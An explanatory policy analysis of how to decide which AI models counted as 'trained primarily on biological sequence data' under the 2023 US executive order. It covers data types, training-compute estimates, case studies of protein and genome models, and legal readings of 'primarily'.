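# Deciding Which AI Models Count as Trained Primarily on Biological Sequence Data

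## What the definition says and the terms needed to apply it

Biological AI models analyse, predict or design molecules such as proteins and DNA. Many of them learn from biological sequence data, which are strings of letters that record the order of units in DNA, RNA or protein. Researchers use these models to predict how a protein folds, to find the stretches of a genome that switch genes on and off, and to design new enzymes and drugs. Biosecurity specialists worry that someone could use the same abilities to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and the US government has looked for a way to identify the models that deserve attention.

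On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required developers of certain AI models to report to the federal government. For most models, the reporting threshold was a very large amount of training computation. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousandth of that amount, but the order did not explain how to identify those models. A sequence-data definition is a rule that picks out models by how much of their training data is biological sequence data. Applying one requires deciding what counts as a sequence, how to measure the share of sequences in the data, and how to treat models that learn from several kinds of data at once.

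### The three tests

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce two jobs. Under part (a), the Secretary was to require reports from companies on their training plans, on who held a model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Under part (b), the Secretary was to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under this duty. An interim rule applied until then, and the biological clause belongs to that interim rule. It contains three tests:

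1. The clause covers "any model that was trained", subject to the two conditions that follow.
2. The training must have proceeded "using primarily biological sequence data".
3. The training must have taken "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations".

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Practitioners usually write FLOP, for floating-point operations. The number 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros.

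The other half of the same sentence covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training data. Between the two compute thresholds, the reporting requirement depended on the data. A developer who trained a model with 10^24 operations, for example, had to report it only if the data were primarily biological sequences. The White House defined 33 terms in section 3 of the order, including "omics", "synthetic biology" and "watermarking", but not "primarily", "biological sequence data" or "trained".

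### "Any model", or only dual-use foundation models?

The order is ambiguous about the first test. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) falls on companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines narrowly. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting hidden parts of its own data, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model trained only on protein sequences does not obviously learn from broad data or work in many contexts. If the interim rule reached only models that also met section 3(k), the biological clause would have covered very few models, and possibly none.

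The wording of the interim rule favours a wider reading. It directs the Secretary to require compliance for "any model" above the threshold, without mentioning foundation models, and it stands in for technical conditions that did not yet exist. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, adopts this reading in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which treats the two thresholds as the two categories of model that had to be reported until Commerce wrote its own definition. A decent argument for the narrower reading is that every item a company had to report about its models under section 4.2(a) concerns "dual-use foundation models", so a company whose model fell outside that class would have had little to report.

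The Commerce Department did not settle whether the order covers only dual-use foundation models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) and wrote in the preamble that the requirements were "intended to apply to dual-use foundation models". But the proposal's operative text covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, with no such limit. The wider reading of the order still seems better, because a clause about models trained mostly on sequences would cover almost nothing if it applied only to models trained on broad data. A drafter who borrows the phrase should state which class of models the rule covers.

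### DNA, RNA and protein sequences

DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of unit called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. Cells copy stretches of DNA into RNA, a related molecule that has U where DNA has T. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, then read the RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid, which the ribosome adds to a growing chain that becomes the protein. Twenty common amino acids make up most proteins, so a protein sequence uses an alphabet of twenty letters.

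For example, the DNA letters ATGGCC become AUGGCC in RNA. The ribosome translates AUG into methionine (M) and GCC into alanine (A), so biologists write the resulting piece of protein as MA. The six DNA letters and two protein letters describe the same stretch of a gene.

A program can translate a DNA sequence into a protein sequence, but it cannot recover the exact DNA from the protein because several codons can stand for the same amino acid. Epoch AI reports that over 95% of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, come from software translation of DNA sequences rather than direct measurement of proteins.

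After a cell makes the chain, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, typically within milliseconds, and can then function. Researchers record this shape, called the protein's structure, as the coordinates of its atoms. A structure is a different kind of data from a sequence, even though both describe the same molecule.

### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

Software cuts text or sequences into tokens before a model learns from them. In a general language model, which is trained mostly on human language and code, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a protein model, it is usually one amino acid. Some DNA models use one letter per token, and others use blocks of several letters. The DNA sequence ATGGCC could therefore count as six tokens or as one, while the protein sequence it encodes, which has two amino acids, would usually count as two.

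The choice of unit can greatly change the measured size of the same dataset. *ProtTrans* (2020), an early project to train language models on proteins, put the protein database BFD at 393 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. If the unit were the protein domain, a section of the chain that folds as a block, the count would fall by a factor of roughly 100.

A new model starts with arbitrary parameter values, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens across a broad body of data, and each error leads to small corrections to the parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. For example, a laboratory might take a protein model that has learned the general patterns of protein sequences and train it on a few thousand more examples to find the sites where drugs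 bind.

Fine-tuning is common in biology because it saves most of the work. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of earlier models. Of those, 58 build on ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta. The White House's 2023 order did not specify whether "trained" meant pretraining, fine-tuning or both. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce counted both stages as "training."

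### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Developers often leave it unpublished, and outsiders then estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training, counting a token again each time it is repeated.

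The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a value that depends on the input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations, in line with the figure in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Working backwards from the error to a correction for every parameter takes about twice as many, or four. Commerce's proposal also counts one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations.

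The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. It leaves out the compute for attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design of language models) compares tokens with one another. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter, accepts that omission for training on short inputs. Attention takes more compute as the input gets longer, so the estimate can be too low for a transformer that processes very long stretches of DNA at once.

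### A model that meets all three tests

The clearest case under the 2023 definition is xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1 trillion protein tokens. The formula gives:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI reports this figure, which is six times the biological threshold. The model also passes the data test on any reading of "primarily", because its training dataset is made up of protein sequences. These came from public collections and include 1.1 billion sequences from metagenomic databases, which hold genetic material recovered in bulk from soil, seawater and similar samples.

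The hardware provides a rough check on the compute estimate. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips between January 18 and June 30, 2023. At a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second each, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. The formula implies that they ran at under a fifth of their peak, which is low for a large training run but believable if there were pauses and failures. Even if the estimate were two or three times too high, the model would still be above the threshold.

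Commerce's proposal would have bound only "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law, and people located in the United States. A Chinese university and a Chinese company could therefore build the one model that plainly fitted the definition and owe no report under that proposal.

Few other models came close to the threshold at the time. Epoch AI counted just over a dozen within a factor of ten of it, but also found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. By the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters, the size of the largest ESM-2, would have to process about 1.1 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

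The largest training runs for biology-specific models in Epoch AI's newer database used around 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the general threshold of 10^26. The first general language model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, when the order was no longer in force. While the order was in force, the biological clause was the only one of its two model tests that any released model in Epoch AI's records had met.

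### The two classes of model behind the wording

A high threshold for models in general and a low one for models trained on sequences make sense if the two groups are separate, as many people thought in 2023. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) divided the AI tools of concern into two classes and began each definition with the training data. Large language models such as GPT-4 are "trained primarily on natural language" and can supply scientific information or guide research. Biological design tools are "trained on biological data" and help people design proteins or other biological agents.

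The two classes carried different risks in this account. A language model can explain a published method and help with a failed experiment, so it would mainly put existing weapons within reach of more people. Design tools would mostly help groups that already have skilled staff and laboratories, and might let them create pathogens worse than any found in nature. Sandbrink expected the combination to be more dangerous than either alone.

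Some models do not fit neatly into either class. ProGen2, for example, works like a language model but learns from protein sequences and generates new ones. Sandbrink classified such models as design tools despite their architecture, because they train on genetic sequences and mostly produce them. The 2023 order appears to follow the same logic, though this is only implied, because its text does not explain the choice of phrase.

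Sandbrink's category never closely matched the order's definition. He wrote of "biological data", which is broader than sequences. Two of the design tools he listed, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, learn from the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and it is far from clear that the order's narrower phrase covers them. The separation between language models and biological design tools has also weakened since he wrote. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model for language, protein sequence and protein structure. The older distinction persists in policy, however. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, part of the final report of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, still sets chatbots trained on internet text beside design tools trained on biological data.

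### Where the law stands

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the order set a lasting precedent by showing that a government can run a reporting rule based on training compute, but that nobody has tested whether the reported figures are reliable when a developer wants to cheat.

The U.S. Department of Commerce had about fifteen months to define "primarily biological sequence data", and there is no sign that it did. It sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. That September, it repeated the phrase in the Federal Register without defining it and said the models would "be addressed in a separate survey", which it does not appear to have published. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the department's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*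 (2024) as a proposal that never became final.

No general federal law has replaced the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, finds that Congress has passed no legislation giving agencies broad authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere. The newest federal measure, a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026, on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. Its duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of biological AI models. A separate policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens but does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern.

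Definitions based on training data have outlasted the order because the reasoning behind them still has support. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that the type of data used to train a biological model is closely tied to what the model can do, including the abilities that worry biosecurity specialists. One of the nine categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database consists of general-purpose models trained on "significant quantities of biological data", which raises the same measurement problem as "primarily". In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of Commerce, instead defined "chem-bio AI models" by what they can help a user do. Yet its examples, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) quotes in a response to the institute, begin with foundation models "trained using chemical and/or biological data". A Senate bill, S. 4069, would direct the National Institute of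 Standards and Technology to establish definitions and standards for making biological datasets ready for use in AI. The bill is meant to help developers use such data, but the agency would have to decide what belongs in a biological dataset, which is also the first decision in applying the 2023 wording.

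## Deciding which biological data count as sequences

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (S. 4069, 2026) defines biological data as information "derived from the structure, function, or process of a biological system". That would include protein structures, brain scans and heart-rate logs. The 2023 order used a narrower phrase, "biological sequence data", which can still be read in two ways.

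On a strict reading, only the strings of DNA, RNA and protein letters count. A broader reading also includes information about a molecule with a known sequence, such as its shape or measured activity. The wording favours the strict reading, since "sequence" would be redundant if any biological data qualified. The best argument for the broad reading is the clause's purpose, because structures and measurements also help give a model the abilities that worry biosecurity specialists.

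The table runs roughly from the clear cases to the doubtful ones.

| Kind of data | What a record contains | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, RNA and protein strings | ATGGCC | Counts | Counts |
| Alignments | Related sequences in rows | Counts | Counts |
| Sequences generated by models | A string with no known natural source | Counts | Counts |
| Functional annotations | "Binds zinc" | Does not count | Counts |
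| Laboratory measurements | A sequence and a measured value | Only the sequence counts | Counts |
| Gene-expression counts | Gene names and a number for each | Does not count | Arguable |
| Three-dimensional structures | Atom coordinates, labelled by amino acid | Only the labels count | Counts |
| Chemical formulas as strings | CCO (ethanol) | Does not count | Does not count |

### Strings of letters

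Raw DNA, RNA and protein strings count on any reading. The order makes no exception for harmless organisms, so a yeast protein counts as much as a protein from a dangerous virus. Most of the strings that count may be harmless, since Epoch AI found that about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB are viral, and only some of those come from known pathogens.

An alignment is a set of related sequences, such as the same protein from a human, a mouse and a zebrafish, that software arranges in rows so that matching positions fall in the same column. A dash marks each position where a sequence lacks a unit. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes a DNA model, GPN-MSA, whose input includes aligned sequences from 100 vertebrate genomes. Each row is a biological sequence, and there seems to be no good reason to stop counting it once it has been aligned. The main argument against counting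 aligned sequences is that one sequence can appear in thousands of alignments, which inflates the total, but a rule for repeats could address this. The dashes should not count because they don't represent units of any molecule.

Sequences generated by other models should count, though they are a slightly harder case because someone could argue that a string is "biological" only if it came from an organism. Generated sequences can work as real proteins. Cai and colleagues report that ProGen, a protein language model, produced artificial lysozymes (enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls) with measurable activity. A model trained on generated sequences learns from the same alphabet as one trained on natural sequences, and an outsider often could not tell which sequences were generated. Excluding them would also let a developer lower a model's sequence share by replacing natural sequences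 with generated ones.

### Annotations, measurements and other strings

Functional annotations state what a molecule does, where in the cell it works or what it binds. Databases store them in the same entry as the sequence, and some models train on both. ProGen, for instance, takes a protein family tag and generates a sequence one amino acid at a time. Under a strict reading, a classifier should count the sequence and leave out the tag, because the tag is a word or code and does not record the order of anything. Training on both is still a fair argument for treating the entry as a unit.

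Laboratory measurements matter more for security. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. Each record pairs a sequence with a number, and the strict reading covers only the sequence, though the number may be more sensitive. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, singles out new data that link the genetic makeup of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. It proposes a lower compute threshold for oversight of models trained on such data. A small table of those measurements could add more dangerous ability to a model than millions of ordinary sequences, while barely changing the share of its training data that counts as sequences.

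Gene-expression data record how much RNA a cell has made from each gene. The strongest argument for counting them as sequence data is that sequencing machines produce them by reading RNA letters. But models usually train on a table of genes and amounts that no longer contains those letters, and each token is a whole gene. Geneformer, for example, turns each cell into a list of genes ranked by expression. This list is a sequence in the machine-learning sense of any ordered series of tokens, but it falls outside the strict reading because its order reflects amounts of RNA rather than the order of units in a molecule.

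Chemists often write small molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which letters stand for atoms and other symbols mark bonds and branches. *Foundation Models for AI-enabled Biological Design* (Moldwin and Shehu, 2025) groups SMILES with protein and DNA strings as "sequence-based" representations. That grouping makes sense for a survey of model designs, because the same kinds of model can process all three, but it is a poor guide to what the legal phrase "biological sequence data" covers. The string CC means ethane in SMILES, two cytosines in DNA and two cysteines in a protein, so anyone classifying the data has to know what the letters stand for. Most SMILES strings describe drug-like molecules that have no biological sequence. The exception is a protein fragment written in SMILES, which should count because the string still encodes the order of its amino acids.

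### What a structure file contains

Structural data is the hardest type to classify and also among the most common. Epoch AI found that the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, was the most widely used dataset in its 2026 database. Of the 1,009 models with known training datasets, 159 used the PDB and 93 used the second most common source, the protein sequences of UniProt.

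A structure file gives each atom's type, the amino acid it belongs to, that amino acid's position in the chain, and three coordinates. In a file for the two-unit protein fragment MA, the methionine's atoms are labeled MET 1 and the alanine's atoms are labeled ALA 2. Reading the labels in order gives the sequence, so anyone who trains a model on complete structure files also has the sequences.

The letters are a small part of the file, though, if each letter and each coordinate counts as one value. *SimpleFold* (2025), which presents a structure predictor, assumes nine atoms per amino acid when it estimates how much computing a model needs. Each atom has three coordinates, so there are 27 coordinates for every letter.

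A supporter of the broad reading would say that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so the structure is a fuller description of the same protein. This argument is strongest for predicted structures, because models compute them from sequences. Predicted structures outnumber experimental ones by thousands to one, with 214 million in AlphaFoldDB and 772 million in ESMAtlas.

An experimental structure supplies information that the sequence alone does not. Determining one can take months or years, and for decades nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from its sequence. A structure predicted by software is still a set of coordinates. Translated protein sequences also come from software, but they count because they are strings.

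### Models that predict structures

AlphaFold 2, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, was the first model to predict protein structures regularly with near-experimental accuracy. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it works. For each protein, training proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The model takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of related sequences. It can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.
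2. It compares positions across the alignment. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so correlated changes are clues to the shape.
3. It places every amino acid at the same point in space, then moves and rotates them in repeated steps until it has coordinates for all atoms except hydrogen.
4. The training software measures the distance between the predicted and the experimental positions and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

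The model also learns to predict letters that the software has hidden or changed in the alignment, much as a protein language model does. DeepMind then used a trained version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 bare sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these and PDB structures.

Whether AlphaFold 2 trained primarily on sequences depends largely on whether the alignments count. The protein's own sequence supplies only one letter for every 27 coordinates, but each additional row of an alignment supplies another letter per position. With 27 rows the letters equal the coordinates, and with 500 rows they outnumber them by more than 18 to one. Alignments with hundreds or thousands of rows are common for well-studied protein families. On a strict reading that counts alignments, AlphaFold 2 is therefore probably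 a sequence model. A developer could reply that the main training objective concerns coordinates and that the alignments only help the model reach them. This is a reasonable point about what the model learns, but the order's wording concerns the data used.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor that also handles DNA, RNA, small molecules and metal ions. It uses diffusion, in which a model learns to remove random noise that software has added to training examples. In AlphaFold 3, the noise is added to the positions of all atoms except hydrogen, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and refines them step by step.

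AlphaFold 3 still depends on sequences. The European Bioinformatics Institute's training page *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* explains that the model predicts a single structure for a given set of sequences and that users can vary the result by modifying the alignment. The small molecules and ions have no sequence, which lowers the share of sequence data somewhat, but AlphaFold 3 probably falls in the same category as AlphaFold 2.

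Some structure predictors don't use alignments. ESMFold needs only a single sequence as input because it builds on ESM-2, which was already trained on a very large number of sequences. Whether sequences make up a high or low share of ESMFold's training data depends on whether ESM-2's training is counted.

### Models that design proteins

ProteinMPNN takes a desired protein structure and proposes a sequence for it, the reverse of what AlphaFold does. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024) calls such models protein sequence design tools, or inverse folding tools. During training, ProteinMPNN receives the coordinates of a protein's backbone, the repeating chain of atoms that links the amino acids. It predicts the amino acid at each position, and the training software checks the prediction against the real sequence. The backbone has four main atoms per amino acid, so there are 12 coordinates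 for each letter of the sequence. Letters therefore make up under 8% of the values, and the strict reading excludes ProteinMPNN even though its whole purpose is to write protein sequences.

RFdiffusion designs new protein backbones. In training, it learns to restore the backbones of known proteins after noise has been added to their coordinates. A user can then start from noise and obtain a shape that no known protein has. Sequences play little part in this stage of training, so the strict reading excludes RFdiffusion too. However, its developers started from RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor trained on sequences and alignments, so a rule that counts the starting model's training data could include RFdiffusion. The broad reading covers both design models because the proteins in their training sets have known sequences.

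Protein designers often use these tools together, generating a backbone with RFdiffusion, designing a sequence for it with ProteinMPNN, and checking with AlphaFold whether the sequence should fold as intended. On the strict reading, only AlphaFold counts as a sequence model. This is awkward for a rule about biological misuse, because Sandbrink listed both RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN among the tools of concern.

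### AlphaGenome and measured activity

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, raises a similar problem, though it doesn't involve structures. It takes a stretch of up to a million letters of DNA and predicts a set of tracks, each giving the level of some activity along that stretch. One track might show how much RNA a type of cell makes from each part of the DNA, and another might show where a particular protein binds. Cai and colleagues class it with AlphaFold as a model trained on paired measurements, which can predict only what researchers have measured.

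There is a good case that AlphaGenome trains primarily on sequences, because DNA letters are its only input, but it learns from a far larger number of measured values. A track at the finest resolution has one value per letter, and AlphaGenome has many more than ten tracks. A related model, ChromBPNet, predicts a single kind of activity at the same resolution, so it has roughly as many measurements as letters. If the definition compares these two counts, adding more measurements to ChromBPNet would move it further from the definition, even though the DNA stayed the same and the model became more capable.

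A drafter could avoid that result by counting only the model's inputs and ignoring the answers it is trained to predict. The table shows how this choice affects the five models. "Yes" means the model counts as trained primarily on biological sequence data.

| Model | Input | Training target | Strict, inputs and targets | Strict, inputs only | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Sequence and alignment | Coordinates and hidden letters | Yes, if alignments count | Yes | Yes |
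| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences, alignments, other molecules | Coordinates | Probably, if alignments count | Probably | Yes |
| ProteinMPNN | Backbone coordinates | Sequence | No | No | Yes |
| RFdiffusion | Noisy backbone coordinates | Original coordinates | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaGenome | DNA sequence | Measured activity | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting only the inputs gives a sensible answer for AlphaGenome but doesn't help classify the design tools. Counting sequence letters will include RFdiffusion only if the model it was developed from is also examined.

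### How existing catalogues classify structure models

Experts have not agreed on how to use the term "biological sequence data". In its analysis of the 2023 order, Epoch AI named AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold and ESMFold as prominent biological sequence models. It also listed structure databases, including the PDB, under the heading "biological sequence data", although a structure is mostly coordinates.

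Epoch AI's later work separates sequence data from structure data. Its *Biology AI Models Documentation* lists sequence data, structure data, measured properties and cell-level data as four distinct kinds of biological data, any of which can qualify a model for its database. An Epoch AI analysis of computing trends contrasts protein language models "trained on biological sequences" with specialised models such as AlphaFold. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, also calls AlphaFold 3 a specialised model. Epoch AI's 2026 database sorts models by purpose and puts structure predictors under protein engineering, so it doesn't show whether structure data count as sequence data.

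Policy writers also use the term "biological sequence data" differently. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, defines AI-enabled biological tools as models "trained on large quantities of biological sequence data". Its examples are AlphaFold 3 and xTrimoPGLM, the protein language model that clearly met the 2023 definition. Bloomfield and colleagues instead wrote "biological sequence and/or structure data", which suggests that they did not expect sequence data to include structure data.

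A loose label does little harm in a survey, and none of these writers was deciding whether a particular company had to file a report. But because they disagree, a regulator could not simply rely on what experts normally mean by "biological sequence data", so the literal words are the safest guide. Someone classifying a model should count letters as sequence data, including those in alignments, and leave out coordinates. A drafter who wants to include design tools should name structures explicitly.

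### Whether the decision matters at 10^23 FLOP

How structures are treated affects a reporting duty only if a structure model is above the compute threshold. The leading structure models appear to have been close to it through mid-2025. In its trends analysis of 361 models, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models had used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. The largest protein language models used roughly 6 × 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, which would put the leading specialised models at about 6 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

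The compute behind specialised models was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a model at 6 × 10^22 FLOP would be followed by one at the 10^23 threshold in about eight months, so the first structure models above the threshold may well have arrived by 2026. This estimate is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the growth rate runs from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year, which puts the wait anywhere from three months to more than five years. The specialised group also includes models that predict properties other than structure, and fewer than half of the 361 models had a compute estimate.

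Compute is also harder to estimate for structure models. The usual formula multiplies parameters by tokens, but much of AlphaFold 2's computation is on pairs of amino acids. A protein of 256 amino acids has 65,536 ordered pairs, and the model updates each pair by comparing it with pairs that involve a third amino acid, so updating every pair once involves almost 17 million combinations. AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back through the network several times. Treating the protein as 256 tokens would therefore greatly underestimate the compute, and a developer near the threshold should instead estimate it from hardware and training time or count the operations in each layer.

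The treatment of structures therefore probably changed few outcomes, if any, while the order was in force. It matters more for a new rule. If the threshold were 10^22 FLOP, the leading specialised models of 2025 would already exceed it, and whether some of their developers had to report would depend on whether the strict or broad reading applied.

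## Measuring whether sequences are the primary training data

After deciding which data count as sequences, whoever is classifying a model must decide whether it was trained on enough of them. The 2023 order covered models trained using "primarily" sequence data, but it set no percentage and no unit of measurement. For a model trained on a mixture of data, the choice of unit can determine whether the order covers it, even when everyone agrees on what "primarily" means.

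### What "primarily" can mean

"Primarily" has three ordinary readings here. It could mean that sequences make up more than half of the training data. It could mean only that they are the largest single part, so a mix of 40% sequences, 35% English text and 25% computer code would qualify. Or it could mean that the model's main abilities come from sequences, whatever their share of the data.

Under the largest-part reading, the answer depends on how whoever classifies the model groups the rest of its training data. English and code together make up 60% of the example, so sequences are not the largest part if both count as "text". The first-importance reading suits the purpose of the rule, but there is no settled way to measure which data a model's abilities come from.

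In US law, a firm can be "primarily engaged" in an activity that makes up less than half of its business. In *Board of Governors v. Agnew* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a 1933 banking law that barred employees of firms "primarily engaged" in underwriting securities from serving as directors of certain banks. The firm earned between 26% and 39% of its gross income from underwriting and always earned more from brokerage. About 15% of its transactions were in underwriting. The Court still held that the firm was primarily engaged in underwriting because its underwriting business was substantial, and it treated the 50% line as irrelevant.

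The Court gave several reasons. The law was preventive, because Congress feared that a director might steer a bank towards securities that his other employer wanted to sell. That temptation existed whether underwriting brought in 30% or 60% of that employer's income. The banking regulator had also warned that the law would apply to no one under a majority test. Finally, Congress had used "engaged principally" elsewhere in the same act, so "primarily" presumably meant something else.

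The Court took a narrower view in *Malat v. Riddell* (1966), a tax case about property held "primarily for sale". It gave the word its everyday sense, "of first importance" or "principally", and treated *Agnew* as an exception justified by that statute's text and purpose. In *Koehring Co. v. Adams* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin had to choose between the two decisions. The government wanted to regulate mobile cranes and drills as motor vehicles, which the law defined as vehicles made primarily for use on public roads. A typical machine drove more than 2,000 miles a year on roads but spent most of its operating time on job sites. The judge followed *Malat*, compared operating time, and ruled for the manufacturers, even though the law was a safety measure. If he had compared miles travelled, road use might well have counted as primary, because a crane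 does not travel far on a building site.

A regulator could reasonably cite *Agnew* to cover models trained on less than half sequences. The biological clause is preventive too, and adding text to a trillion protein tokens does not remove what a model can learn from the proteins. But the Court's other reasons don't apply. The clause would still cover many models under a majority test, because many protein and DNA models train only on sequences, and it does not use "principally" as a contrasting term. A "substantial" threshold would also leave developers unsure whether 15% or 30% was enough, although the Court thought the word definite enough for an agency to apply.

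More than half is therefore the best reading of the 2023 wording, and Epoch AI reads it the same way. An assessor who finds a share between about a quarter and a half should still record it, because an agency could adopt the *Agnew* reading. A drafter can avoid the dispute by stating a percentage in the rule.

### Units for the sequence share

The sequence share is the amount of biological sequence data divided by the total amount of training data, with both in the same unit. At least five units are available:

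- Records: the entries in a dataset, such as proteins, genomes or web pages.
- Characters: the letters of a DNA, RNA or protein string, or the letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks of a text.
- Tokens: the tokens in the dataset, each counted once.
- Tokens processed: the same tokens, counted again each time the model trains on them.
- Compute: the FLOP that training takes for each kind of data.

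Justice Rutledge noticed the same difficulty in *Agnew*. In a footnote to his U.S. Supreme Court concurrence, he pointed out that a majority test would require a choice between comparing gross volume, gross profit or net profit. He thought the agency should be the first to make that choice. By analogy, the Commerce Department would have been responsible for choosing the unit for measuring sequence share.

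### One corpus in different units

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion letters of DNA and 400 billion tokens of English text. Each text token is about four characters long, so the text contains about 1.6 trillion characters. The table shows what share of this corpus is sequence data when measured in different units.

| Unit | DNA | Text | Sequence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, DNA as whole genomes of 5 million letters | 200,000 | 400 million | 0.05% |
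| Records, DNA in pieces of 1,000 letters | 1 billion | 400 million | 71% |
| Characters | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 38% |
| Tokens, one DNA letter each | 1 trillion | 400 billion | 71% |
| Tokens, six DNA letters each | 167 billion | 400 billion | 29% |
| Tokens processed, six letters each, DNA seen three times and text once | 500 billion | 400 billion | 56% |

The record counts assume an average document has 1,000 text tokens. Records are the worst unit, because a developer can store the same DNA as a few long entries or as many short ones. File size, which data catalogues often list, is not much better, because four DNA letters fit into one byte, while an English character usually takes a full byte. In tightly packed files, the DNA would be only about 14% of the corpus.

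A character count doesn't depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits data into tokens. But it gives DNA more weight than protein, since a gene has three DNA letters for every amino acid it encodes. A developer who replaced protein sequences with the genes for them would triple the character count.

The token counts depend on how developers split DNA into tokens, which they decide for technical reasons unrelated to the law. Six-letter blocks shorten the input, so the model can take in a longer stretch of DNA at once, while single letters make it easier to represent a mutation at one position. If the six-letter blocks overlap, with each starting one letter after the previous one, the corpus again has about 1 trillion DNA tokens, and the share goes back to 71%.

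The tokenizer also affects the compute test. With six letters per token, a dense model with 20 billion parameters that passes through the corpus once processes 567 billion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. That is below the 10^23 threshold, and the sequence share is 29%, so the model fails both tests. With one letter per token, the same data becomes 1.4 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the sequence share is 71%, so the model meets both tests.

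Tokens processed are the best unit for applying the 2023 wording. The order covers models trained "using" sequence data, which refers to the data processed in training rather than the data the developer stored. Repeated data also add to the compute that the same clause measures. The strongest objection to this unit is that the choice of tokenizer can change the result, so an assessor should also calculate the share in characters, counting repeats. For the corpus with DNA seen three times, that share is 3 trillion out of 4.6 trillion characters, or 65%. The token share is also above half, so the choice of unit does not matter here. When the two shares fall on opposite sides of half, the order gives no clear answer, and the assessor should report both.

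Neither count should include padding, the blank tokens that software adds to bring short records up to a fixed length. Protein records vary a lot in length, so padding could noticeably raise the sequence count.

### When the share of compute differs from the share of tokens

For a dense model of fixed size, the share of compute spent on sequences equals the share of tokens processed. Take the formula 6 × N × D, and let D_s be the number of sequence tokens processed and D_o the number of all other tokens. The compute share is:

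(6 × N × D_s) ÷ (6 × N × D_s + 6 × N × D_o) = D_s ÷ (D_s + D_o)

The factor 6 × N cancels because every token passes through the same parameters. For the corpus with repeated DNA, the compute share is 500 billion out of 900 billion tokens, or 56%.

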